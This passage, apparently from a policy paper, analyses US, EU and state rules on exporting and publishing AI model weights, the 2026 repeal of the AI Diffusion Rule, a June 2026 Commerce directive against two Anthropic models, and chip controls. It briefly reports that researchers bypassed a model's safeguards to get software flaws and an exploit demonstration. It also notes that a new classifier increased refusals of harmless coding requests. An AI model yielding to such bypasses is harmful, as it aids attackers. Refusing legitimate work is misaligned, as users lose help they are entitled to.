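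A limit set as a share of the base model's training compute has the opposite weakness, because it allows very large modifications to large models. If the base was trained with 10^27 operations, a company could add up to 3.3 × 10^26 without exceeding the EU's limit, which is more than three times the threshold for a frontier model in California and New York. The EU's limit matches BIS's allowance when the base was trained with 7.5 × 10^25 operations, because a third of that is 2.5 × 10^25. It is stricter than BIS's allowance for smaller base models, and more lenient for larger ones as long as R stays at or below 10^26.

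A fixed threshold is easier to apply than a share, because nobody has to estimate the compute used to train the base model. A share-based threshold can also miss large cumulative changes when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each add 30 percent to the compute of the version they received, the total more than doubles, although none has added a third to its version. The guidelines don't specify whether the "original model" is the first version or the latest.

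Both kinds of threshold miss changes that take little compute but make a model more dangerous. Endal and colleagues raise this objection to the EU threshold, and the tampering experiments described earlier support it. The Commission can still apply its broader test of significant change, but that test gives modifiers no number to rely on.

### What open release changes

A company could avoid the export rule by publishing a model's weights. Publishing them does much less to exempt the company from EU and state laws, and sometimes triggers duties under those laws.

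In the EU, the provider of an open model does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply it to companies building on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based abroad. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. If the model has systemic risk, all of these duties apply even if it is open, so the first company in the table would not avoid any of them by publishing its model.

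The Commission also defines openness more strictly than section 734.7 does. A license that requires very large companies to ask for separate permission does not qualify, so Llama's 700-million-user clause would disqualify it. Developers may check users' identities as long as they do not unfairly exclude people, for example because of their country of origin.

SB 53 contains no exemption for open models. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so a frontier developer must publish its report by the day it publishes a model's weights. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to consider, before publishing a covered model, what others might turn it into.

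## What applies to open models and their derivatives after the repeal

Since November 19, 2026, a company has been able to fine-tune an open model with as much compute as it likes, keep the result private and send it to most foreign customers without a license. The remaining restrictions depend on who will receive the weights, what they will do with them, or whether the Commerce Department has singled out the model. The government has also focused on the chips that foreign developers need to train models.

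### From suspension to repeal

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind and replace it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The announcement did not amend the regulation, so ECCN 4E091 stayed on the control list, and a company that wanted to send weights above the threshold to Brazil still legally needed a license. The law firm Pillsbury says companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. Most presumably relied on the non-enforcement policy, which protected them only as long as BIS kept to it.

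BIS first tried to revise the text in February 2026, when it sent a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. BIS had described the rule in its regulatory agenda as a plan to rescind portions of the AI Diffusion Rule and issue a simpler framework. It withdrew the rule in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

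The repeal came eight months later, as one part of an interim final rule mostly about chips. BIS issued this rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.)

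According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091 and several license exceptions. The exemption for published weights, the fine-tuning allowance and the instructions for counting synthetic data were all notes to that entry, so the repeal removed them too. Published weights remain outside the EAR because section 734.7 already excluded them. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to models specified in ECCN 4E091, so it no longer covers any models.

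BIS kept two provisions of the 2025 rule that concern chips: a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

### What can still restrict a private derivative

Private weights held in the United States remain subject to the EAR if they count as technology or software, which is debatable. Items subject to the EAR without their own entry on the control list fall into a residual category, EAR99, and most of them can go to most countries without a license. For example, an American company might take an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and privately train it with another 4 × 10^25. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, its application to send the weights to a Brazilian bank would have faced a presumption of denial, but it can now ordinarily send them without a license.

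An American company generally needs permission before it helps a bank in Iran, Cuba or North Korea install and adapt an open model. Embargoes on these countries cover nearly everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, and the Treasury Department's sanctions also restrict services. The company can still post the model's weights on a website that Iranians can reach.

The Entity List restricts exports to specific foreign organizations that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Most listings require a license for anything subject to the EAR, so an exporter must check the customer's name whatever the customer's country, even if fine-tuning the model took only one chip and a few hours. In 2025 BIS extended these requirements to companies at least half owned by listed organizations, then suspended the extension for a year, with its return scheduled for November 10, 2026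 (Federal Register, 2025). S&P Global (2026), citing figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that BIS had added no organizations to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

End-use and end-user controls depend on what the exporter knows. A company generally needs a license if it knows that an item will help develop weapons of mass destruction or will go to the military intelligence service of a country such as China or Russia. Americans can also need a license to support such work, even if they supply nothing subject to the EAR. An engineer who fine-tuned a published model for Chinese military intelligence could not rely on the base model being free to download.

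A derivative can also fall under a control-list entry unrelated to AI. If a manufacturer fine-tunes an open model on controlled technical data, such as data about missile guidance, and the finished model can reproduce that data, sending the weights abroad could amount to exporting the data. This restriction doesn't depend on how much compute was used, so an exporter would have to check the training data.

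Finally, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter saying it now needs a license for a particular item, customer or destination. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish it. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS has used these letters increasingly, including for Nvidia's sales to China. The letters usually concern particular customers and often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). In June 2026 Commerce used such a letter to cut off an AI model worldwide.

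### The directive of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such use and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes the letter. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government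 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared such users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026).

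Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns a specific set of countries, while the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing diversion, but finds no precedent for using that section to restrict every foreigner. As for the statute, four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology (Representative Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

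Kessler told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not necessarily require it. His statement about letters in general does not settle whether Commerce can skip the statutory process when it also invokes its power over emerging technologies.

The underlying facts were also in dispute. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's, which was that the bypass was narrow and turned up only minor flaws.

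Anthropic later tested less capable models on the same material. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Kimi K2.7, a later model in Moonshot's Kimi K2 line, found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration. If so, Commerce had restricted access to a hosted model over an ability that a foreign developer was also supplying. The four House members had asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the capability of concern. But the comparison does not settle how dangerous Fable 5 was, because a different bypass might have exposed abilities that Kimi K2.7 lacked. Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a bypass that did so broadly.

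### How the order ended

In the first days after the order, Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order.

Commerce lifted the license requirement in two steps. On June 26 it dropped the requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that appropriate safeguards were in place. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement entirely for both models, in a letter that Cybersecurity News (2026) quotes. Anthropic restored access the next day.

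The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests for help with code. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. It is unclear how much of this resulted from the order, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, but a license requirement with no end date gave Commerce considerable leverage.

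OpenAI had a milder experience in the same month. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As a result, no court decided whether Commerce had the power it claimed.

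### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The main legal question was whether Anthropic exports anything when a person in Toronto types a prompt and receives a response. Under BIS's advisory opinions on cloud software, it did not. Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

Export law applies most naturally to weights, because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Anthropic needed some of those employees to repair its safeguards.

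Another possibility is that the model's answers are the controlled technology. The statute defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use other items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. The answers, at least, do cross a border. However, this theory would justify restricting particular answers more readily than banning every foreign user, since most of them want help with email or spreadsheets. To justify a ban, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

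The third possibility is access to the running model, which seems closest to the letter's wording. Harvard Law Review argues that this reading stretches the regulations too far. The deemed export rule applies when someone releases technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed.

Commerce's best reply is probably that access gradually gives away part of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay compares this with object code, which the EAR exclude from the rule on deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is good, but distillation has become routine among AI developers, while reconstructing source code has never been routine among ordinary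 software users.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill suggests that Commerce lacks this power under existing law, but doesn't prove it, since legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt. Together with BIS's own opinions, the bill makes the case against the order stronger than the case for it.

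If a cloud company hosts published weights, foreign users gain access only to something already outside the EAR, but Commerce's theory would apply if the company hosted a private derivative. Cursor keeps the weights of Composer 2.5 on its own servers, so it could have served foreign customers under ECCN 4E091 even if the model had been many times larger. But a letter like Anthropic's could require it to cut off those customers.

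### Named models instead of a compute threshold

The June letter applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" and to no other company's models, regardless of size. It did not specify a number of operations. Kessler attributed the decision to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model."

| | ECCN 4E091 | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| What brought a model under control | Training compute, after exemptions | Its name in the letter |
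| Foreign use through an app or API | Allowed | License required |
| Foreign employees of an American developer | Permanent regular staff exempt | License required |
| Advance warning | Developers could estimate their own compute | None in the regulations |

ECCN 4E091 was still on the control list that June, although some commentators said it had already been rescinded. BIS could in principle have started enforcing it. But even if Anthropic had trained Fable 5 with more than 10^26 operations, the entry would not have stopped foreigners from using the model through an app, which is what Commerce wanted to prevent.

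A letter can single out an ability that compute does not measure. It could also name a private derivative that had received only a few chip-hours of fine-tuning, since the fine-tuning allowance no longer applies and never covered letters. The risk is remote for most companies. It is greater for those whose models are good at hacking or biology, and they have no published test for determining whether they are safe.

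Commerce could not use section 744.22(b) in this way against weights that anyone can already download, because the section covers only items subject to the EAR. The outcome is less clear if a letter reaches a developer the day before a planned release. The weights would still be private, so the license requirement could apply to any export. But posting them would make them published, and section 734.7 does not require the developer to ask BIS first. Nobody seems to have tested which provision would prevail, and such an order would directly raise the constitutional problem of prior restraint.

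### Restricting the chips

Even if a developer plans to publish its model, export controls on chips can restrict its ability to train it. BIS began applying chip controls to model training on May 13, 2025, the day Commerce announced the rule's suspension. Its policy statement warned that companies might need a license if they knew that advanced chips would be used to train AI models for firms from China or other arms-embargoed countries, where the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covered chips that cloud companies already had as well as new shipments. BIS was interpreting its existing end-use controls, and a cloud company with no reason to suspect a military purpose could largely continue as before.

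The November 2026 rule adds section 744.24, which requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The requirement applies even without a military purpose, and also when a data center already has the chips and later changes how it uses them. BIS will decide applications case by case.

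The rule sets the limit at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, giving it a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

At 35 percent of peak speed, 760 chips would need about 260 days to perform the 5.9 × 10^24 operations estimated for Kimi K2.5. They would need nearly four years to perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations, a plausible figure for Kimi K3. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve both times without changing the TPP. Below the limit, a Chinese laboratory could still do useful research and fine-tuning, but it could not train the next large open model on a competitive schedule.

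It also cannot easily spread the work among several sites, because BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Unconnected centers could each stay below the limit, but splitting one training run among them would tend to require the sort of connection that makes them count together.

Data centers that already exceed the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop, because it does not consider them the same national security threat. Someone will have to verify that chips rented for recommender systems are not also used to train language models. BIS relies on data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including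 who ultimately owns them.

Separately, BIS now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion likely. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Brazilian bank can now receive private weights without a license, but it may have trouble obtaining the chips to run them.

The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had treated the sale of cloud computing power as outside the EAR since 2009, and that the November rule narrows this position without abandoning it. The rule regulates what happens to the chips, so BIS did not need to argue that a customer who rents a processor in Malaysia has received an export. This makes the rule legally safer than the June letter. Morrison Foerster still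 finds some of BIS's statements about past data center arrangements contestable. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

### What the chip rule means for open models

Moonshot remains free to publish any model it can train, and American companies remain free to download and fine-tune it. But the rule could make these releases less frequent. Chinese laboratories had used overseas data centers to access Nvidia chips they could not import. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

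The estimate fits Moonshot's recent pace, since the company released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. It also assumes the worst case, and it comes from people who may have an interest in making the rule look damaging. BIS might grant some licenses, and Moonshot could turn to Chinese chips or find further savings in its training methods, as it has before.

A slowdown would also affect American companies. Cursor built both of its 2026 Composer models on Kimi K2.5. A company that depends on Chinese open models may have to wait longer for a better base model, use an American one, or pay to train its own. The rule can't reach weights that are already public, so developers can keep fine-tuning Kimi K3 for years, whatever happens to Moonshot's supply of chips.

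### Pending proposals

The Remote Access Security Act, as it stood in June 2026, would give BIS clear authority over remote access to items subject to the EAR. This would strengthen the government's power to regulate hosted closed models and private derivatives. Published weights would remain outside the EAR, but the chips running them would be subject to it, so a company that hosts an open model for foreigners could come under new rules.

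BIS could also bring back a control on closed weights without waiting for Congress. The law firm Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that warrant control but have no entry of their own, once it has identified technical parameters for the models that concern it. Every developer would then at least know which models were controlled. BIS has not announced a plan to do this.

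For now the administration prefers a voluntary process. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on such releases. He also said that companies that stay outside the process now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." That warning may give developers reason to doubt that the process is voluntary, and Conner's description of a later, unpublished framework as de facto licensing suggests that the doubt remained in October.

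In August a group of senators asked the government for the standards it uses to decide that a model is too dangerous to release, export or offer to foreign nationals (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). In June Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, had urged officials to consider how to protect model weights from theft by China and other adversaries, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Theft was one of BIS's original reasons for controlling closed weights, and the repeal also ended the security conditions that the AI Diffusion Rule would have attached to storing them abroad.

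Further restrictions on chips may come sooner. The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) that, as of December 3, 2026, Congress was considering stricter controls in the annual defense bill. Like the November rule, such controls would affect the cost and pace of training open models, but developers could still publish the models they trained.

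## The case for and against exempting published weights

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company that had trained a private derivative past the rule's limits would have needed a license to send the weights to one bank in Brazil, but it could have posted the same weights without a license for everyone, including the bank, to download.

The mismatch was limited because companies from the nineteen listed destinations did not have to apply for a license if they met the security conditions of License Exception AIA, and because there still seems to be no published model above 10^26 operations. But BIS wrote the rule for models that developers were about to build, so it also has to make sense for a published model of that size.

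### The argument that the rule was incoherent

The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Sending powerful weights abroad is dangerous because hostile governments or terrorists may obtain them.
2. Publication reaches every recipient that a private transfer could reach.
3. Nobody can undo publication.
4. A rule should not treat a more dangerous act more lightly than a less dangerous one.

If all four are true, BIS should have controlled publication at least as strictly as private transfers, or controlled neither.

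The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its explanation of the rule that exporting advanced models to any foreign destination raised the risk of theft or diversion, and that "there is risk even when the end user is a validated entity" in an allied country with strong export controls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, called the theft of weights a potential "compute shortcut" in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, since a thief gets the model without the chips needed to train it. IAPS was writing about models stored abroad, but a government that downloads a published model also gets it without those chips, and doesn't have to steal it.

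NTIA raised the same worry in the 2024 report that BIS cited in support of the exemption. It warned that developers in countries of concern could learn about architecture and training techniques from open models, and that their work could undercut the aim of US controls on chips.

Publishing weights almost by definition reaches more people than providing them privately. But a private customer may also get training code, documentation and help from the developer's engineers.

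The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can recall weights after release. Strictly speaking, nobody can recall a private copy either, because the recipient may have duplicated it. But a private exporter, unlike a developer that publishes its weights, knows who received the file, can require security measures by contract and has someone to sue if the file leaks.

The premise that a rule should never be easier on the more dangerous act is the weakest of the four. A government can reasonably allow a riskier act if it does enough good. How much good would publication have to do? Let p be the chance that a private transfer ends with the weights in hostile hands, and H the harm if it does. Let b be the benefit of the private transfer and B the benefit of publication. Publication raises p to roughly 1. If only harms and benefits count, blocking the private transfer makes sense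 when b < pH, and allowing publication makes sense when B > H. Both can be true only if

B/b > 1/p

If one private transfer in fifty would leak, publication has to bring more than fifty times the benefit of the private transfer. A general-purpose model that thousands of companies and laboratories will build on could easily do so. A model fine-tuned to detect fraud at one Brazilian bank probably could not, since few others would have much use for it. BIS exempted both kinds of model, although it had the first kind in mind when it described the benefits of openness.

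Even if the condition is met, publication also has to do more good than harm in absolute terms, which is hard to show for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

The mismatch makes the rule inconsistent, but commercial self-interest is a good reason to expect few abuses. A company that has spent $40 million on a private derivative will seldom publish it to win one foreign customer, because its competitors would get the product for free. Most of the transfers that BIS wanted to review would therefore have stayed private.

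### What the exemption's defenders rely on

Several of the reasons for leaving publication alone depend on facts about AI models, and some of those facts have changed.

| Premise | January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models are less capable than closed ones | BIS and other agencies judged that they were | Still true, but the gap is a matter of months |
| No open model has used more than 10^26 operations | True as far as BIS knew | Apparently still true |
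| Publication lets many people test models and build defenses | Plausible for the models of the time | Plausible, but the risks have grown with the models' abilities |
| Export law leaves published material alone | True, with exceptions for encryption and gun files | Unchanged |
| Foreign developers will publish comparable models anyway | Chinese developers were close behind | Largely true, but Beijing may restrict releases |

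BIS relied most on the gap in capability between open and closed models. That gap reflects which models developers usually choose to publish, so it does not answer the argument above, which is about two ways of sending the same weights. It also offers only temporary protection. If open models trail by four months, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January may be free to download in May.

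Some abilities may make a model dangerous to publish even if closed models are far ahead of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a model with expert-level skill in virology could let people without training engineer catastrophic biological weapons.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the rule affected no open-weight models and that its thresholds would rise as those models advanced. The exemption worked as Carnegie described, but the threshold probably would not have risen before the repeal.

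The argument about testing and defense is now central to the industry's case. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated July 24, 2026, argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. It also argues that many independent teams will find more vulnerabilities than one company can. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and a country that relies on a few of them is vulnerable if any one fails.

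The law firm Mishcon de Reya gives a more concrete reason in its review of Anthropic's proposals for regulating open models. Security professionals sometimes need to reproduce an attack on a system they have permission to test, or to analyze tools that criminals are using. Such work can trigger a closed provider's policies even if the tester has written authorization, and Mishcon considers running open weights locally the only reliable way to do it at present. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports the general point, since the classifier that allowed the model to come back online also led to more refusals of harmless requests about code.

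The letter's comparison with open-source software does not hold for deliberate misuse, however. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers issue a fix, and users have good reason to install it. If an open model turns out to give useful help with a pathogen, the developer can publish a safer version, but the people who wanted that help will keep the old one. The signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse." Openness may therefore protect users from a model's defects much better than it protects the public from people who misuse the model.

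BIS exempted published weights because of section 734.7, but that doesn't settle whether they should be exempt. BIS could have amended the section, as it did for encryption, within the limits of the First Amendment.

### Whether restrictions would be futile

Many opponents of restrictions now argue that such rules would achieve little. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a paper from April 2026, compares weights with encryption software in the 1990s, which governments failed to contain because anyone could copy it. Export controls work reasonably well on centrifuges, which are hard to copy and easier to trace. The paper concludes that closing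 access to open models moves the security problem to places where governments can see less of it.

The effectiveness of a restriction depends on how soon someone else publishes an equivalent model. If an American developer withholds a model and a comparable foreign one is released first, attackers wait only until the foreign release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats this as a question of welfare economics in which rivals can release their own models. Epoch AI's 2026 figures suggest that the foreign equivalent arrives after about four months for general ability and six to seven for cyber capabilities. Even a permanent American ban might therefore delay attackers by only that long.

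A four-month delay may have some value, depending on who has access to the model during it. Software companies could use the time to repair flaws the model had found, which is roughly why Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to selected partners for defensive work. But a ban would also keep the model from defenders who aren't anyone's selected partners, and they might need it more than a large company does.

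Futility is also a poor reason to treat publication and private transfers differently. If a Brazilian bank can download an equally good Chinese model, stopping an American company from sending the bank its private weights also achieves little. Note 2 to ECCN 4E091, the exemption for weaker closed models, was meant for this situation but probably would not have helped. The futility argument favors dropping both controls, as BIS eventually did.

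The argument that a restriction would be futile also fits awkwardly with the claim that open models lag. If open models are far behind, publication is fairly harmless, but restricting the publication of frontier weights might preserve the gap. If foreign open models have nearly caught up, a restriction achieves less, but BIS's original reason for thinking publication harmless has weakened. In January 2025, defenders of the exemption could rely mostly on the gap, but by the end of 2026 they had to rely more on futility.

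### Predicted incentives

A rule that requires a license for private transfers but not for publication gives some developers a reason to publish. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted in early 2025 that foreign developers might turn to open source as an "escape hatch." Their weights came under US jurisdiction if they had trained a large model on controlled American chips, but they could have removed the weights from BIS's control by publishing them.

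The temptation to publish weights to avoid a license would have varied greatly among developers. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that nobody else has, so they would lose far more by publishing than they could gain from avoiding a license. A state-backed laboratory in the Gulf might mainly want prestige and local users, and a chip or cloud company earns money when other people run the model, so both could lose little by giving the weights away. The rule would therefore have encouraged publication mostly among developers who had less to lose from it, and who might also have had less reason to invest in safeguards.

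The fine-tuning allowance created a different incentive, which was to stop training just below the limit. A company planning to add 2.7 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 could have avoided the license requirement by cutting the run by about 7 percent, with hardly any noticeable difference in the model. Economists call a cluster of cases just below a legal limit "bunching." If the rule had come into force, bunching of derivatives just below 2.5 × 10^25 operations would have been evidence that it was changing what developers did.

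Foreign customers would also have had a reason to avoid private American derivatives. A Brazilian company that expected BIS to refuse a license could download an open model and pay someone local to fine-tune it. The rule did not favor Chinese base models over American ones here, but Chinese developers offered more of the best ones. CSIS predicted a broader response, with countries outside the listed group building their own mid-level AI technologies to depend less on Washington.

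### What happened instead

Nobody has observed the rule causing any of these effects, because Commerce abandoned enforcement before exporters had to comply. Developers did publish many strong models in 2025 and 2026, but they had other reasons. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, attribute China's support for open weights to its shortage of compute. Publishing models also gives Chinese chipmakers something to optimize their products for, and takes advantage of the lack of any US legal tool for regulating weights that are already public. Only this last motive has much to do with the exemption, and it would have existed without ECCN 4E091, since section 734.7 is much older.

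There is also no evidence of bunching around the allowance. One of Cursor's two Composer models was probably above it and the other below, but two models from one company are too few to show a pattern. Their total compute was also so far below 10^26 that Cursor would have had no reason to care about the allowance.

Reliance on open base models is easier to observe. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (consensusdrift) describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Fifty are language model projects, and 40 of those disclose how they build their models. Nineteen start from an existing open-weight model, 17 train from scratch and 4 do both, so 23 of the 40 depend on open weights at least partly. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models.

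These figures show how much other governments would have at stake if open releases stopped, but not whether US export policy drove anyone to open models. Cost alone could explain that choice, since an open base is free and training a good one from scratch is very expensive.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Chinese companies are repeating Huawei's strategy in telecommunications by giving the model away, selling products and services around it, and profiting from the customer's dependence. That dependence is weaker than with a hosted model, because the customer keeps the weights if the relationship ends. But a customer that relies on one developer's cloud, tools and future releases may still find it hard to leave.

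The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of restricting one American developer while others remain free. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody 2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain because comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. This may have contributed, but the evidence is mixed, since Commerce lifted the order only after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. The order also concerned access to hosted models and lasted less than three weeks, too short to show whether customers would have switched permanently to open models.

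### Where companies and policy groups stand

The July 2026 letter has an unusually broad list of signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to expand access to compute for startups and researchers. It also defends distillation as a common technique, but accepts that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern.

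According to Tech Policy Press, the industry campaign was reacting to administration officials who had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation from American models. On the day of the letter, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that the American and Chinese governments had both signaled plans to rein in open-weight models.

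Anthropic is not among the signatories. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported the AI Diffusion Rule and asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights," though its detailed recommendations dealt with chips, country tiers and enforcement. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. Rozenshtein reports that he argued officials should be able to stop or discourage a company from deploying a frontier model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

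Companies on both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run their own models, and cloud companies can rent out computing power to run open models they didn't train. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would face less competition if strong open ones were harder to publish. These interests are a reason to check the companies' factual claims, but they don't refute them. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and they signed the letter.

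The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) docket listed 67 public comments on the rule by May 16, 2025, according to the Federal Register. Some commenters accepted the framework but wanted to change its treatment of open models. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) supported the rule as a way to reduce catastrophic risks and proposed changes to how it defined controlled models in relation to open-weight ones. IAPS wanted a strong successor to the rule that would secure important models stored abroad. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had applauded the controls on closed weights when BIS announced them, calling chips and weights critical parts of the AI supply chain.

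A comment published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took the opposite view. It described the worldwide spread of American models as itself a resource, because only global use gives developers the data they need for research. This is a better argument for hosted models than for published weights, because a company does not normally see what people do with a model they run on their own machines.

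The trade group TechNet made the most direct request about the exemption. Its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) asked the Commerce Department to "remove the regulatory distinction between open and closed source models." Commerce could have done that by requiring licenses for both kinds of model or for neither. TechNet presumably wanted lighter treatment for closed models, since it warned that a restrictive approach would push innovation toward China.

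Stout answers a critic who called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier development. Stout thinks the critic misunderstands how markets create value, and favors a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. The critic's worry is reasonable for a developer whose customers would switch to a free model, but much less so for a company like Cursor, which invested heavily because an open base was available.

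### Testing before publication

One alternative, supported in *Superintelligence Strategy*, is to let developers publish most models but require them to test the most capable ones first. The paper acknowledges that open weights have clear benefits and help safety research, but recommends thorough testing and independent evaluation before the release of any model that may be able to help create weapons of mass destruction. It calls releasing the weights irresponsible if the model does have that ability.

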